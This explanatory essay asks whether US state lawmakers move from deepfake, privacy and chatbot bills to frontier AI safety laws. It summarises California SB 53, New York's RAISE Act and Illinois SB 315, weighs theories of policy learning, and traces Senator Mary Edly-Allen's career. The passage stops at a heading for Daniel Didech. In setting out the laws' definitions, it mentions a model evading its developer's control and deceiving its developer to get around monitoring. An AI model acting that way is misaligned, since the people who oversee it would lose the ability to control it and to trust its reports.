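# Do lawmakers who start with deepfake, privacy and discrimination bills go on to sponsor frontier AI laws?

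## Two kinds of AI bill and the lawmakers who sponsor them

State legislatures write much of the law on artificial intelligence in the United States. Most of their AI bills deal with harm the technology already does, such as fake sexual images of real people, chatbots that talk to teenagers about self-harm, and software that unfairly turns down job applicants. Far fewer deal with the risk that the most advanced AI models could help to kill many people or destroy property on a vast scale. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws against that risk since September 2025. Congress has not passed a similar law. When Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that federal politicians had so far been unwilling to pass one, according to the Daily Herald.

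Each of these laws had a lawmaker who chose to introduce it. It is an open question whether working on deepfakes, privacy and discrimination leads lawmakers to take up catastrophic risk or keeps them from it. The answer has practical value for anyone who wants more or fewer frontier laws.

### What a sponsor does

A bill in a state legislature needs a member to introduce it and keep pushing for it. That member is the sponsor, or in Colorado the "prime sponsor". *Bill Sponsor Basics*, by Gilroy, Dohr and Chapman, is the updated edition of a 2016 guide from the Colorado legislature's legal staff. It describes a prime sponsor who introduces the bill, explains it in committee and on the floor, and typically finds the witnesses who testify for it, while co-sponsors only add their names. The prime sponsor must also recruit a member of the other chamber to carry the bill there before its third reading,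 the last stage in the first chamber.

Much of a sponsor's work is asking others to act on the bill, and nobody else is responsible for doing this if the sponsor stops. The Wisconsin Legislature's checklist for members includes asking the committee chair for a hearing, arranging testimony, following up on concerns raised at the hearing, preparing any needed amendments, and then asking the chair for the session at which the committee acts on the bill.

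A sponsor's knowledge matters most when bargaining begins, because a sponsor who cannot tell a clarified definition from a removed duty can give away most of a bill without noticing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the California frontier bill, lists thirteen changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Some clarified definitions, while others removed whole duties, such as an independent audit.

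Gilroy and colleagues note that a Colorado member may be first-chamber prime sponsor of only five bills unless the leadership allows more. A bill about a disaster that has not happened therefore uses one of those places, which could have gone to a bill on a problem voters are already complaining about.

When a bill fails, a lawmaker has to try again. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the forerunner of all three frontier laws. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, returned the next year with the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's persistence was only part of the reason it passed. After the veto, Newsom had convened an expert working group, and SB 53 followed its recommendations, though it still took a senator to turn them into a bill.

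Californians call the lawmaker behind a bill its "author" and use "sponsor" for an outside organisation that backs it. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors in this sense. Elsewhere, and in what follows, "sponsor" means the lawmaker.

### Present-harm bills and frontier bills

Illinois has enacted a clear example of each kind of bill. One is HB 1806, from 2025, a present-harm bill, meaning a bill on harm AI already causes, such as deepfakes, privacy violations, biased decisions or unsafe chatbots. It lets licensed therapists use AI only for "supplementary support" and prohibits AI therapy services without a licensed professional, according to *The State of State AI*, a survey by Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum.

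The other Illinois example, SB 315, is a frontier bill, meaning one that places safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models because of catastrophic risk. Its duties apply to the few companies that train these models, regardless of how their customers use them.

Bills aimed at present harms can be far-reaching. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered "high-risk" systems across many kinds of important decisions, and drew enough opposition that legislators cut it back heavily in 2026. Its duties applied when a system was used in a decision about somebody's life, whereas frontier bills impose duties on developers based on the scale of training.

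Newsom based his objection to SB 1047 on this distinction. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Developers would also have needed to be able to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, replied that size and cost were the wrong test, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even when it did something trivial. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, which addressed "specific, known risks". He still agreed with Wiener that the state should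 not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### What the three frontier laws require

The main definitions are worded almost identically in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act from the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is whoever trains one. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

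Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
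- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Some sources give other figures, partly because the bills changed during the legislative process. An earlier analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts SB 53's threshold at more than 100 deaths.

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, how they respond to the results, and how they protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits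 and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports | within 15 days | within 72 hours | within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year |
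| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, but the amended New York act has no such protection.

These laws are fairly light, since none sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not publishing one, for breaking it, or for lying about it. Illinois goes furthest by also requiring an audit. The auditor can have no financial stake in the developer and must get access to unredacted material, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing from the law firm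 Morrison Foerster, calls this the first such mandate in the country. SB 53 once contained an audit duty, due to start in 2030, but it was removed as one of the thirteen concessions.

The laws are alike because the later ones drew on the earlier ones. New York's legislature passed its own version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated changes, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the changes replaced much of the text with California's and removed a separate test based on $100 million in training costs. Illinois then built on both laws. Anyone drawing lessons from the sponsors' careers should keep in mind that the three enacted laws are closer to versions of one law than to three independent ones.

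### How rare frontier bills are

Counts of state AI bills vary widely because trackers include different kinds of bills. Gluck and colleagues found 210 bills in 42 states in 2025. They counted bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, including some on government purchasing. They left out bills that only mention AI, bills that change criminal law, and bills on elections, housing and several other fields. They say other trackers put the year's total above 1,000. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

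In the Future of Privacy Forum's chart of its 2025 bill count, "Frontier/Foundation" bills make up 2.9 percent. That is six bills if the total is 210, or seven if it is the roughly 239 entries that the chart's other percentages imply. High-risk automated decisions, generative AI, employment and health each have a share three to four times as large. A separate "AI Safety" category makes up another 5.4 percent. Even if every bill in it were about catastrophe, which seems unlikely, the two categories together would be less than a tenth of the total.

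The real share of frontier bills is probably lower than 2.9 percent. The count is designed to include laws that put duties on companies, so it picks up frontier bills but misses the many deepfake bills that amend criminal codes or election law. If the total were a thousand bills, the same seven frontier bills would make up less than 1 percent.

The figures for 2026 are rougher. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report estimates of at least 240 new bills by 1 February, not counting those held over from 2025. They list Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah among the states considering frontier bills. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) found that legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots alone, while only "a handful" of states had taken up frontier bills like California's and New York's.

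Frontier laws are also rare among enacted AI laws. Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159 state AI laws in 2025, including the California and New York frontier laws. The count was not limited to laws on private industry. By 1 July 2026 the states had added 109 more, 14 of them on companion chatbots or similar products. By then Connecticut had adopted whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees but nothing else from the California model. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

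Two cautions apply to all these numbers. First, a bill's subject can change. SB 315 entered the Illinois Senate in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans, so anyone sorting the 2025 bills by their original wording would have put it under consumer lending. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, a floor amendment replaced the entire text before the Senate passed it on 21 May 2026. Second, political circumstances can influence which subjects lawmakers choose. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, but named child safety and data centres among the areas that federal policy should leave to the states. Brennen thinks this may have helped steer legislators towards those two subjects, but notes that both would probably have drawn plenty of attention anyway.

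### One question, four explanations

Most AI bills address present harms and few address frontier AI, so almost any lawmaker who has worked on AI for a few sessions will have a present-harm bill on record. The order of a lawmaker's bills therefore proves little by itself. There are four main ways to find out whether the earlier work affected the decision to sponsor a frontier bill.

The learning explanation is that work on present-harm bills gives a lawmaker the knowledge, contacts or motives that lead to a frontier bill. A senator who has spent two sessions on deepfakes knows roughly how the models work, which researchers will take a call and which industry arguments to expect, and may have come to distrust the companies. Volden and Wiseman, in *Legislative Effectiveness*, make the same point about state lawmakers in general: working on new proposals gives them experience that helps with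 harder problems.

Starting with deepfake, privacy and discrimination bills could also make lawmakers less likely to sponsor frontier AI laws, an explanation called anchoring. A lawmaker who first encounters AI as a consumer problem, with a victim, a company and a remedy, may keep seeing it that way. They may then apply the same approach to new products in later bills and see catastrophic risk as a subject for other lawmakers.

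Another possible explanation is selection, meaning that the earlier work had no effect on what lawmakers sponsored later. Some lawmakers like technology, or represent districts where many people build it, and would have sponsored both kinds of bill in any order. Deepfake bills would then have come first only because deepfakes appeared before frontier AI.

In the outside-supply explanation, an advocacy group or a company writes a frontier bill and then looks for a member likely to sponsor it. It treats a record on AI as a sign that a member might agree, regardless of what the member learned from earlier bills.

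More than one of these can be true of the same person. A group that has already drafted a bill might choose a senator because she learned about AI while working on a privacy bill.

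## What theories of lawmaking predict

Learning, anchoring, selection and outside supply would each leave a different pattern in a lawmaker's record, and the theories behind them help to work out which patterns to look for. Almost none of this theory concerns AI. Political scientists developed it by studying Congress, British economic policy and school reform, and psychologists contributed experiments in which people guessed numbers. The predictions here about AI bills are therefore inferred from their arguments, and some of these researchers might not accept them.

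### Why anyone takes up a new subject

Signé (2026) points out in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that governments lack the attention and money to deal with every problem, so only some reach the agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave policy entrepreneurs much of the credit for what reaches the agenda. These are people who invest time and reputation in getting a particular policy adopted. He thought that problems, proposals and political moods develop more or less separately, so an entrepreneur keeps a proposal ready and waits until a problem is prominent and the mood is favourable.

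Kingdon's entrepreneurs need not hold office and can work for an interest group or a research organisation. So the sponsor of a frontier AI bill may be the entrepreneur, or may be a senator whom an entrepreneur persuaded to carry it.

Mintrom (1997), in *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation*, tested whether policy entrepreneurs affect what legislatures consider and approve. A mail survey of education policy elites in every state identified entrepreneurs promoting school choice in 26 states. Where they were present and active, legislatures were significantly more likely to consider school choice and to approve it, after Mintrom controlled for rival explanations. Mintrom and Vergari (1998), in *Policy Networks and Innovation Diffusion*, found that entrepreneurs who were more involved in policy networks were more likely to achieve their legislative goals.

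Both studies are good evidence that advocates matter. But they begin with people who are already advocates, so they don't show what led those people to become advocates, which is the question about frontier sponsors. The finding on networks also has more than one possible explanation. A lawmaker may have built up useful contacts while working on deepfake bills, or a network of advocates may have sought out a lawmaker.

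### What earlier bills could teach

The political scientist Peter May distinguished three kinds of learning in 1992, and *How Different Forms of Policy Learning Influence Each Other* (Biegelbauer, 2016) builds on the distinction. Instrumental learning is about which policy tools work and how to implement them. Social learning is about the problem itself, including what the policy should cover and what it is for. Political learning is about tactics.

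A lawmaker who has sponsored a deepfake bill might have learned that a deadline for removing images works better than a fine, which would be instrumental learning. They might also have learned that an industry group drops its opposition once small firms are exempt, which would be political learning. Either lesson would help as much with another deepfake bill as with a frontier bill. So a reason to write a frontier bill has to come from social learning, such as a growing belief that the danger lies in what a model can do, regardless of who uses it.

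The kinds of learning may still work together. Biegelbauer studied Austrian research and technology policy from the 1980s to the 2000s through 48 expert interviews, and concluded that learning about political strategy gave people more opportunity to act on what they had learned about policy tools and goals. By analogy, a lawmaker could worry about catastrophic risk for years but do nothing until they had learned from a few smaller AI bills how to get one passed.

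Peter Hall's work gives a reason to doubt that small lessons add up to a large one. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, Hall (1993) defined social learning more broadly than May, as a deliberate attempt to adjust the goals or techniques of policy in response to experience and new information. He sorted policy changes by depth, using the example of help for elderly people with money problems. Raising the pension is a first-order change because it alters only the setting of an existing instrument. Replacing the pension with another instrument is a second-order change. A third-order change alters the policy's goals as well as its instruments and settings.

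In Hall's terms, raising the fine for deepfakes changes a policy's setting (a first-order change), and replacing a criminal penalty with a duty on platforms changes its instrument (a second-order change). A bill to prevent mass deaths has a different goal, which makes it a third-order change. Hall argued that first- and second-order changes "do not automatically lead to third order changes", so a lawmaker could refine deepfake law for years without sponsoring a frontier bill.

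Hall's example of a change in goals was Britain's move from Keynesian economics, which used public spending and taxes to fight unemployment, to monetarism, which put control of inflation first. It began with events Keynesians could not explain, especially inflation and unemployment rising together. Governments tried to adapt Keynesian policies to cope, but this failed, and the Treasury lost authority. Most British economists were still Keynesians when Margaret Thatcher and a few other Conservatives took up monetarism. They wanted to solve Britain's economic problems, but they also liked that monetarism gave them new arguments for cutting public spending and weakening the unions.

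If lawmakers change their minds in a similar way, they should do so after a harm that their earlier bills could not handle. But Hall studied a national government over two decades, and a single senator can change direction much faster than the British Treasury.

Research on legislatures also addresses why a lawmaker would learn a technical subject. In *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991), Krehbiel emphasised the legislature's need for expertise and members' incentives to acquire it, disputing the common view that Congress is organised mainly so that members can trade favours.

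The argument grew out of a formal model in Gilligan and Krehbiel's *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987). In the model, a committee can make the effort to find out exactly what each possible policy would do. The other members can see that it has done so, but not what it found. If they are free to rewrite the committee's bill, the committee has less influence over the result and often does not make the effort. If they can only accept or reject the bill, the effort is more likely to be worthwhile. On this account, lawmakers learn about AI when they expect to gain something from the knowledge. Gilligan and Krehbiel also note that committee members may arrive with knowledge of a subject or develop it as they go, which is roughly the dispute between selection and learning.

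Their model makes knowledge very easy to reuse. A policy's outcome equals the policy plus one unknown number, so anyone who learns the number knows what every policy would do. Hirsch and Shotts (2012), in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, objected that much expertise can't be reused this way. Their example is American health reform. Ways to save money in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, could have helped pay for almost any reform, liberal or conservative. But knowing how to hold down costs in a government-run health plan is useless to someone designing a fully private market.

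Working on AI bills probably teaches lawmakers some things that carry over to other AI issues and some that do not. Technical knowledge and contacts among researchers remain useful when a senator moves on to catastrophic risk, but knowing the legal definition of an intimate image or the rules for licensing therapists, the subject of Illinois's HB 1806, does not. So if the learning explanation is right, frontier sponsors should come more often from lawmakers whose earlier bills dealt with developers than from those whose earlier bills amended the criminal code.

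Hirsch and Shotts also offer a reason why outside groups supply finished text. In their model, a bill has a political position, *x*, and a quality, *v*, which everyone values. A legislator's payoff is *v* minus a loss that grows with the distance between *x* and the legislator's preferred position. Suppose the loss is the square of that distance, and the quality disappears if anyone moves the bill to another position. Other legislators could then move a bill of quality 4 to their own preferred position and get a payoff of zero, so they will accept the original if it is no more than 2 units away. The better a bill is drafted, the further it can be from what other legislators prefer and still be accepted. Hirsch and Shotts suggest this may be why think tanks and interest groups often recommend exact wording. A sponsor who cannot redraft that wording has to accept its aims too.

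### Why earlier bills could narrow a lawmaker's view

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that how people define a problem affects who gets to deal with it, and that a definition can hold for decades and then change within a few years. Their best-known case is nuclear power. While Americans associated it with progress and cheap energy, a small, friendly circle of officials and companies ran the policy. After critics redefined it as a danger, other congressional committees, the courts and state regulators got involved.

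Bills that treat AI as a consumer problem go to consumer committees, whose members and witnesses see AI the same way, which reinforces that view. But that view need not exclude other AI issues. The California Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection analysed SB 53, a frontier bill.

Hall described a similar trap, in which officials work within a "policy paradigm", a set of ideas that determines what they take the problem to be and which goals and tools they consider. They rarely examine it because they take much of it for granted. *Policy learning and policy change* (Moyson, Scholten and Weible, 2017) reviews research on why learning seldom changes policy. One reason is that people involved in policy hold rigid preferences and tend to favour what they already believe over information that challenges it. The review also cites Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's view that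 learning mostly alters secondary beliefs and so produces small changes.

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. People had started from a number they knew was random and had not moved far enough away from it.

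That experiment shows how a number affects an estimate of another number, so applying the idea to the framing of an issue is an analogy. Deepfakes and engineered pandemics are not points on a scale, and there is no correct answer against which to measure a lawmaker's error. The people in the experiment also answered on the spot, while a senator has months and a staff. The work on problem definition and rigid beliefs supports the anchoring explanation better than the experiment it is named after, and experiments on real legislators test it more directly than either.

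### What each explanation predicts

These theories make different predictions about the order of a lawmaker's bills, how their content changes, what the sponsor knew before the frontier bill, and who drafted that bill.

| | Order of bills | Change in content | Sponsor's earlier knowledge | Who drafted the frontier bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Present-harm bills first, then a frontier bill | Gradual move from users and victims towards developers and testing | Little at the start, growing with each AI bill | Sponsor and staff, helped by experts they met through earlier bills |
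| Anchoring | Present-harm bills first, and more of them afterwards | New products, same consumer remedies | Good on consumer harm, thin on catastrophic risk | Sponsor and staff, so that even a frontier bill has a consumer frame |
| Selection | Either order, apart from when each subject became topical | No trend caused by the earlier bills | Interest in technology before any AI bill | No clear prediction |
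| Outside supply | Either order, including a frontier bill first | Sudden change | Possibly very little | Advocates or a company, perhaps adapting another state's law |

The order of a lawmaker's bills is the easiest of these predictions to check but the least useful, because deepfakes became topical first and bills on them would tend to come first anyway. Lawmakers whose first AI bill was a frontier bill are more informative, since they cannot have learned from sponsoring earlier ones. Anchoring is hard to test because hardly any lawmakers sponsor frontier bills. If a senator sticks to deepfakes, the record alone cannot show that the early bills were the cause.

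Changes in the content of a lawmaker's bills are more useful evidence if they happen in steps. Suppose a senator's second bill requires companies to disclose their training data, the third requires them to test for bias, and the fourth regulates frontier AI. The senator looks like someone who is learning, although a senator with a long-standing plan might also start with the easy parts. If a senator goes from a criminal deepfake bill to a complete frontier framework within a few months, it looks more like someone else supplied the framework.

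The best evidence would be what a sponsor knew and when, but nobody can observe that directly. Political scientists have learned to be wary of sponsors' own accounts of how they came to a subject. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland sorted official responses to disasters into five patterns and found full policy learning in only one, where a careful investigation led to matching changes. The "lessons" that officials announce can simply be goals they held before the disaster. A senator who tells a reporter that deepfakes were a wake-up call may be describing what happened or just using a good way to introduce a bill. Questions the senator asked at a hearing two years earlier are better evidence because they are harder to change to fit a later account.

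Drafting can also mislead. In the mid-1970s, British Treasury officials had a new system for capping public spending ready before the Labour government took office, and they presented it to the chancellor when a suitable problem arose. Hall reports that it worked fairly well. An earlier scheme, a system of credit control that the Bank of England designed in 1971, went badly. The Treasury lacked the expertise to examine it fully, gave it a cursory review and promoted it to ministers as a way to encourage competition between banks. The money supply grew by 60 percent in 1972–73, and the government brought back quantitative controls.

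In both cases someone else wrote the policy, but that is weak evidence of how well the politicians understood it. The sponsor of a frontier AI bill may use text written by an outside group and still know exactly what each clause does. The duties a sponsor gives up when opponents ask for changes are better evidence of that understanding.

Learning can also lead lawmakers away from frontier bills. Hall noted that governments can learn bad habits. A lawmaker might study catastrophic risk carefully and conclude, rightly or wrongly, that regulating biased hiring software is a better use of their time. Their list of bills would look the same as one produced by anchoring. To tell the two apart, one would have to know whether the lawmaker had considered frontier bills and rejected them or had never considered them.

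### How selection can imitate learning

A simple count of who sponsors what can be badly misleading. In an invented legislature of 1,000 lawmakers, 100 are keen on technology, and 60 of them sponsor present-harm bills. Of the other 900, 100 sponsor present-harm bills. Lawmakers learn nothing from sponsoring these bills, so doing so doesn't change their chance of sponsoring a frontier bill, which is 10 percent for those keen on technology and 1 percent for the rest.

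| Invented example | Lawmakers | Frontier sponsors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-minded, with a present-harm bill | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Technology-minded, without one | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Others, with a present-harm bill | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Others, without one | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| **Everyone with a present-harm bill** | 160 | 7 | 4.4% |
| **Everyone without one** | 840 | 12 | 1.4% |

In the last two rows, lawmakers with a present-harm bill are three times as likely to sponsor a frontier bill as those without one, entirely because a larger share of them are technology-minded. Technology-minded lawmakers make up 60 of the 160 with a present-harm bill, but only 40 of the 840 without one.

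The simple count could even suggest learning when earlier work holds lawmakers back. If, in the same legislature, work on a present-harm bill halved a lawmaker's chance of sponsoring a frontier bill, as a strong form of anchoring would imply, the expected number of frontier sponsors among the 160 would fall from 7 to 3.5, or 2.2 percent. That rate would still be above 1.4 percent.

Comparing technology-minded lawmakers only with each other, and the rest only with each other, solves the problem in theory, because the original rates are equal within each group. But nobody has a list of the technology-minded members in a real legislature. A researcher has to guess who they are from signs that predate a member's first AI bill, such as an earlier career in software or several bills on broadband.

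### Why successful sponsors are not enough

The obvious way to study frontier laws is to look at what the people who passed them did before. In the invented legislature, 7 of the 19 frontier sponsors (37 percent) have a present-harm bill, compared with 16 percent of all members. Their histories would be accurate and would appear to support learning. Real cases are even harder to interpret, because a deepfake or privacy bill from every frontier sponsor would mean very little if nearly all their colleagues interested in AI had one too.

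Studying only enacted laws adds a further distortion, because their sponsors both introduced a frontier bill and got it passed. Experienced lawmakers tend to be better at passing difficult bills of any kind, so many of these sponsors will have long records even if experience had nothing to do with their interest in frontier AI. Sponsors whose frontier bills died in committee belong in the comparison, as do lawmakers with several AI bills who never introduced a frontier bill.

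The best comparison would involve lawmakers who came to present-harm bills for reasons unrelated to their own interests. A researcher writing for LSE (2017), a London School of Economics blog, used this kind of design to study why members of congressional committees are unusually active on their committee's subject. One possible reason is that committees give them staff and powers that make activity easier. The researcher followed four cohorts of House members through their first four terms, between 1987 and 2000, and used archival records of seat requests to separate members who had asked for their seat from those who had not.

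A similar study of AI might look for lawmakers who were put on a technology committee without requesting it, or who inherited a deepfake bill from a colleague who left. If they went on to sponsor frontier bills more often than otherwise similar members, that would be good evidence for learning, while sponsoring them less often would favour anchoring. To test outside supply, a study would need to know which lawmakers the advocates approached and which of them refused. Without the refusals, it couldn't tell whether a record on AI makes a lawmaker more willing to sponsor a bill or just more likely to be asked.

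Even a well-designed comparison would be limited by the small number of lawmakers. Suppose that, among the 100 technology-minded lawmakers in the invented example, work on present-harm bills doubled the chance of sponsoring a frontier bill, from 10 to 20 percent. With 60 lawmakers in one group and 40 in the other, chance alone would typically move the measured gap by about 7 percentage points, so a study would usually fail to detect a true 10-point gap at the standard threshold for statistical significance. The real number of frontier sponsors is also small. Until it grows, dated drafts, hearing records and the careers of lawmakers who did not sponsor frontier bills will be more informative than sponsorship rates.

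## The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws

Five lawmakers were the lead sponsors of the three frontier laws. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 53 in California, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, and Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored SB 315 in Illinois. Only Edly-Allen's record clearly shows a move from deepfakes to catastrophic risk over several years. Wiener seems to have started with a frontier bill, and the other three are harder to classify.

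### Mary Edly-Allen

Edly-Allen's background is in education. Her official profile, the Illinois General Assembly's *Mary Edly-Allen (D)*, lists a degree in education, a master's in curriculum and instruction, a job as assistant director of adult education at a high school, and experience teaching night classes to people learning English. The item closest to a technical credential is her time on the board of the Illinois Science Olympiad. She served a term in the state House from 2019 and joined the Senate in 2023.

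Edly-Allen's first AI bill was SB 1392, which would have let victims of deepfakes sue. She had introduced it by 10 March 2023, according to press releases in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Caucus News*. A House bill on the same subject, HB 2123, became law instead. She took it through the Senate in May, and the governor signed it on 28 July. It allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly makes, distributes or solicits a fake of another person without consent in order to harass, extort, threaten or harm them.

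At the time, she called deepfakes "a way to deploy gender-based violence" and complained that the people behind them faced no consequences. These reasons had little to do with computing, but they fit the rest of her work, which includes bills on domestic violence, trauma-informed services and misconduct at universities. Concern for victims seems to have led her to AI. This counts against the selection explanation in her case, since nothing in her official biography suggests she was already keen on technology.

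In January 2024 she proposed a broader law, SB 2786, the Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Forgeries Act* (2024). It would also have let people sue over fakes spread with reckless disregard for the harm, or fakes meant to incite violence or interfere with an official proceeding, including an election. The bill exempted parody and clearly labelled fakes unless they appeared to be sexual images. The same year she took HB 4875 through the Senate, which let artists and music studios sue over unauthorised digital replicas. The Illinois Senate Democrats reported that she thanked the Motion Picture Association and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Software Alliance, for their help.

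Both bills still aimed mainly at whoever made or spread the fake. Her next bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Provenance Data Requirements Act* (2025), would instead have required companies that provide generative AI tools to attach provenance data, a record of where content came from, to whatever their tools generated. It would also have placed duties on large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices. She introduced it as SB 1929 on 6 February 2025, and it stalled that April.

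Edly-Allen's record is the best evidence for learning in any of the five careers. Over two years, her bills moved from allowing lawsuits against people who misuse a tool to regulating the company that supplies it, which is the gradual change that the learning explanation predicts. A provenance bill is still about deception, though, and requires some understanding of how AI companies label their output but not of how they test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

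The step to frontier AI was much more sudden. Edly-Allen's profile lists her as chief sponsor of about fifty Senate bills in 2025 and early 2026. Of those from 2025, only the provenance bill is plainly about AI, though another protects location data. Early in 2026 she filed six AI bills, two on the safety of frontier models and one each on election advertising, companion chatbots, provenance and product liability. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* that senators held two days of hearings that April on nearly 50 bills about AI, privacy, data centres and related subjects. Part of the increase in her AI bills therefore came from a general rush to legislate.

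She filed the two frontier bills on the same day, 3 February 2026. *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) combined frontier safety with child-protection plans, which are published plans for protecting minors from an AI product. It applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot developers with at least $25 million, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) covered only frontier developers and used the same defined terms as California's law. The attorney general would have set up the incident reporting system under SB3261, while SB3312 sent reports to the state's emergency management agency.

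The senator filed two bills with different approaches to catastrophic risk on the same day, which suggests that the frontier provisions did not develop from SB 1929. If she had worked out her own approach, she probably would not have filed two. At least one of the bills, SB 3261, was the Senate version of a bill by Didech. The double filing doesn't show that she failed to understand either bill, because lawmakers sometimes file several versions to keep their options open in negotiations.

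Edly-Allen's next decisions help test the anchoring explanation. In May she gave up the version with child protection and backed SB 315, which came out of talks among the main interested parties. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that she attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" from those talks. She kept the annual audit by an outside firm, arguing that developers should not be left to report on themselves. The audit stayed in the bill despite objections from TechNet and a coalition of AI startups, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026).

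She kept the audit and traded away the children's provisions, though she might have been expected to do the opposite if her first AI bills had fixed her attention on consumer harm. Still, giving up those provisions was a smaller concession than it seems, because SB 315 was one of several AI bills moving at once, and she could leave part of the chatbot problem to the others. One of them, which the Senate passed 57–0, required AI companies to detect signs that a user might be suicidal and refer them to a crisis line, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

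SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 and became law in July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### What Edly-Allen learned, and from whom

Edly-Allen came closest to explaining herself at the April hearing, where, Schweikert reported, she argued that government had got social media wrong, must not repeat the mistake with AI, and should act on lessons it had already learned. In May she pointed to the speed of AI's adoption, telling reporters that Netflix took ten years to reach 100 million users and Facebook four and a half, while ChatGPT took two months. At the signing she spoke of acting before "a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

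None of these reported remarks mentions deepfakes. The lesson she cites comes from a failure to regulate social media in time, and anyone who had followed the news for ten years could have drawn it without sponsoring any bills. Her deepfake work may well have made the lesson feel more urgent, since in 2023 she was already complaining that a technology had spread while the law did nothing about the people abusing it. This link is plausible, but it is an inference from similar wording three years apart.

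Edly-Allen's contacts from her earlier bills don't support the learning explanation much either. TechNet, which she thanked for its work on the replica bill, told senators in 2026 that it was still worried about the audits in SB 315. The strongest evidence on catastrophic risk at the April hearing came from Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. He testified that at least three leading developers had said their models might give real help to novices trying to build biological weapons. Edly-Allen's two frontier bills were already two months old, so his testimony can't have led her to file them.

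Didech is more likely to have interested her in frontier AI. He had a frontier bill a year before she did, and by April 2025 they were already working together on HB 1278, a law protecting domestic violence survivors from retaliation at work, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. If he did interest her in frontier AI, the connection may have come more from her work on violence against women than from anything she learned about AI. No public statement by either of them settles whether he did.

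### Daniel Didech

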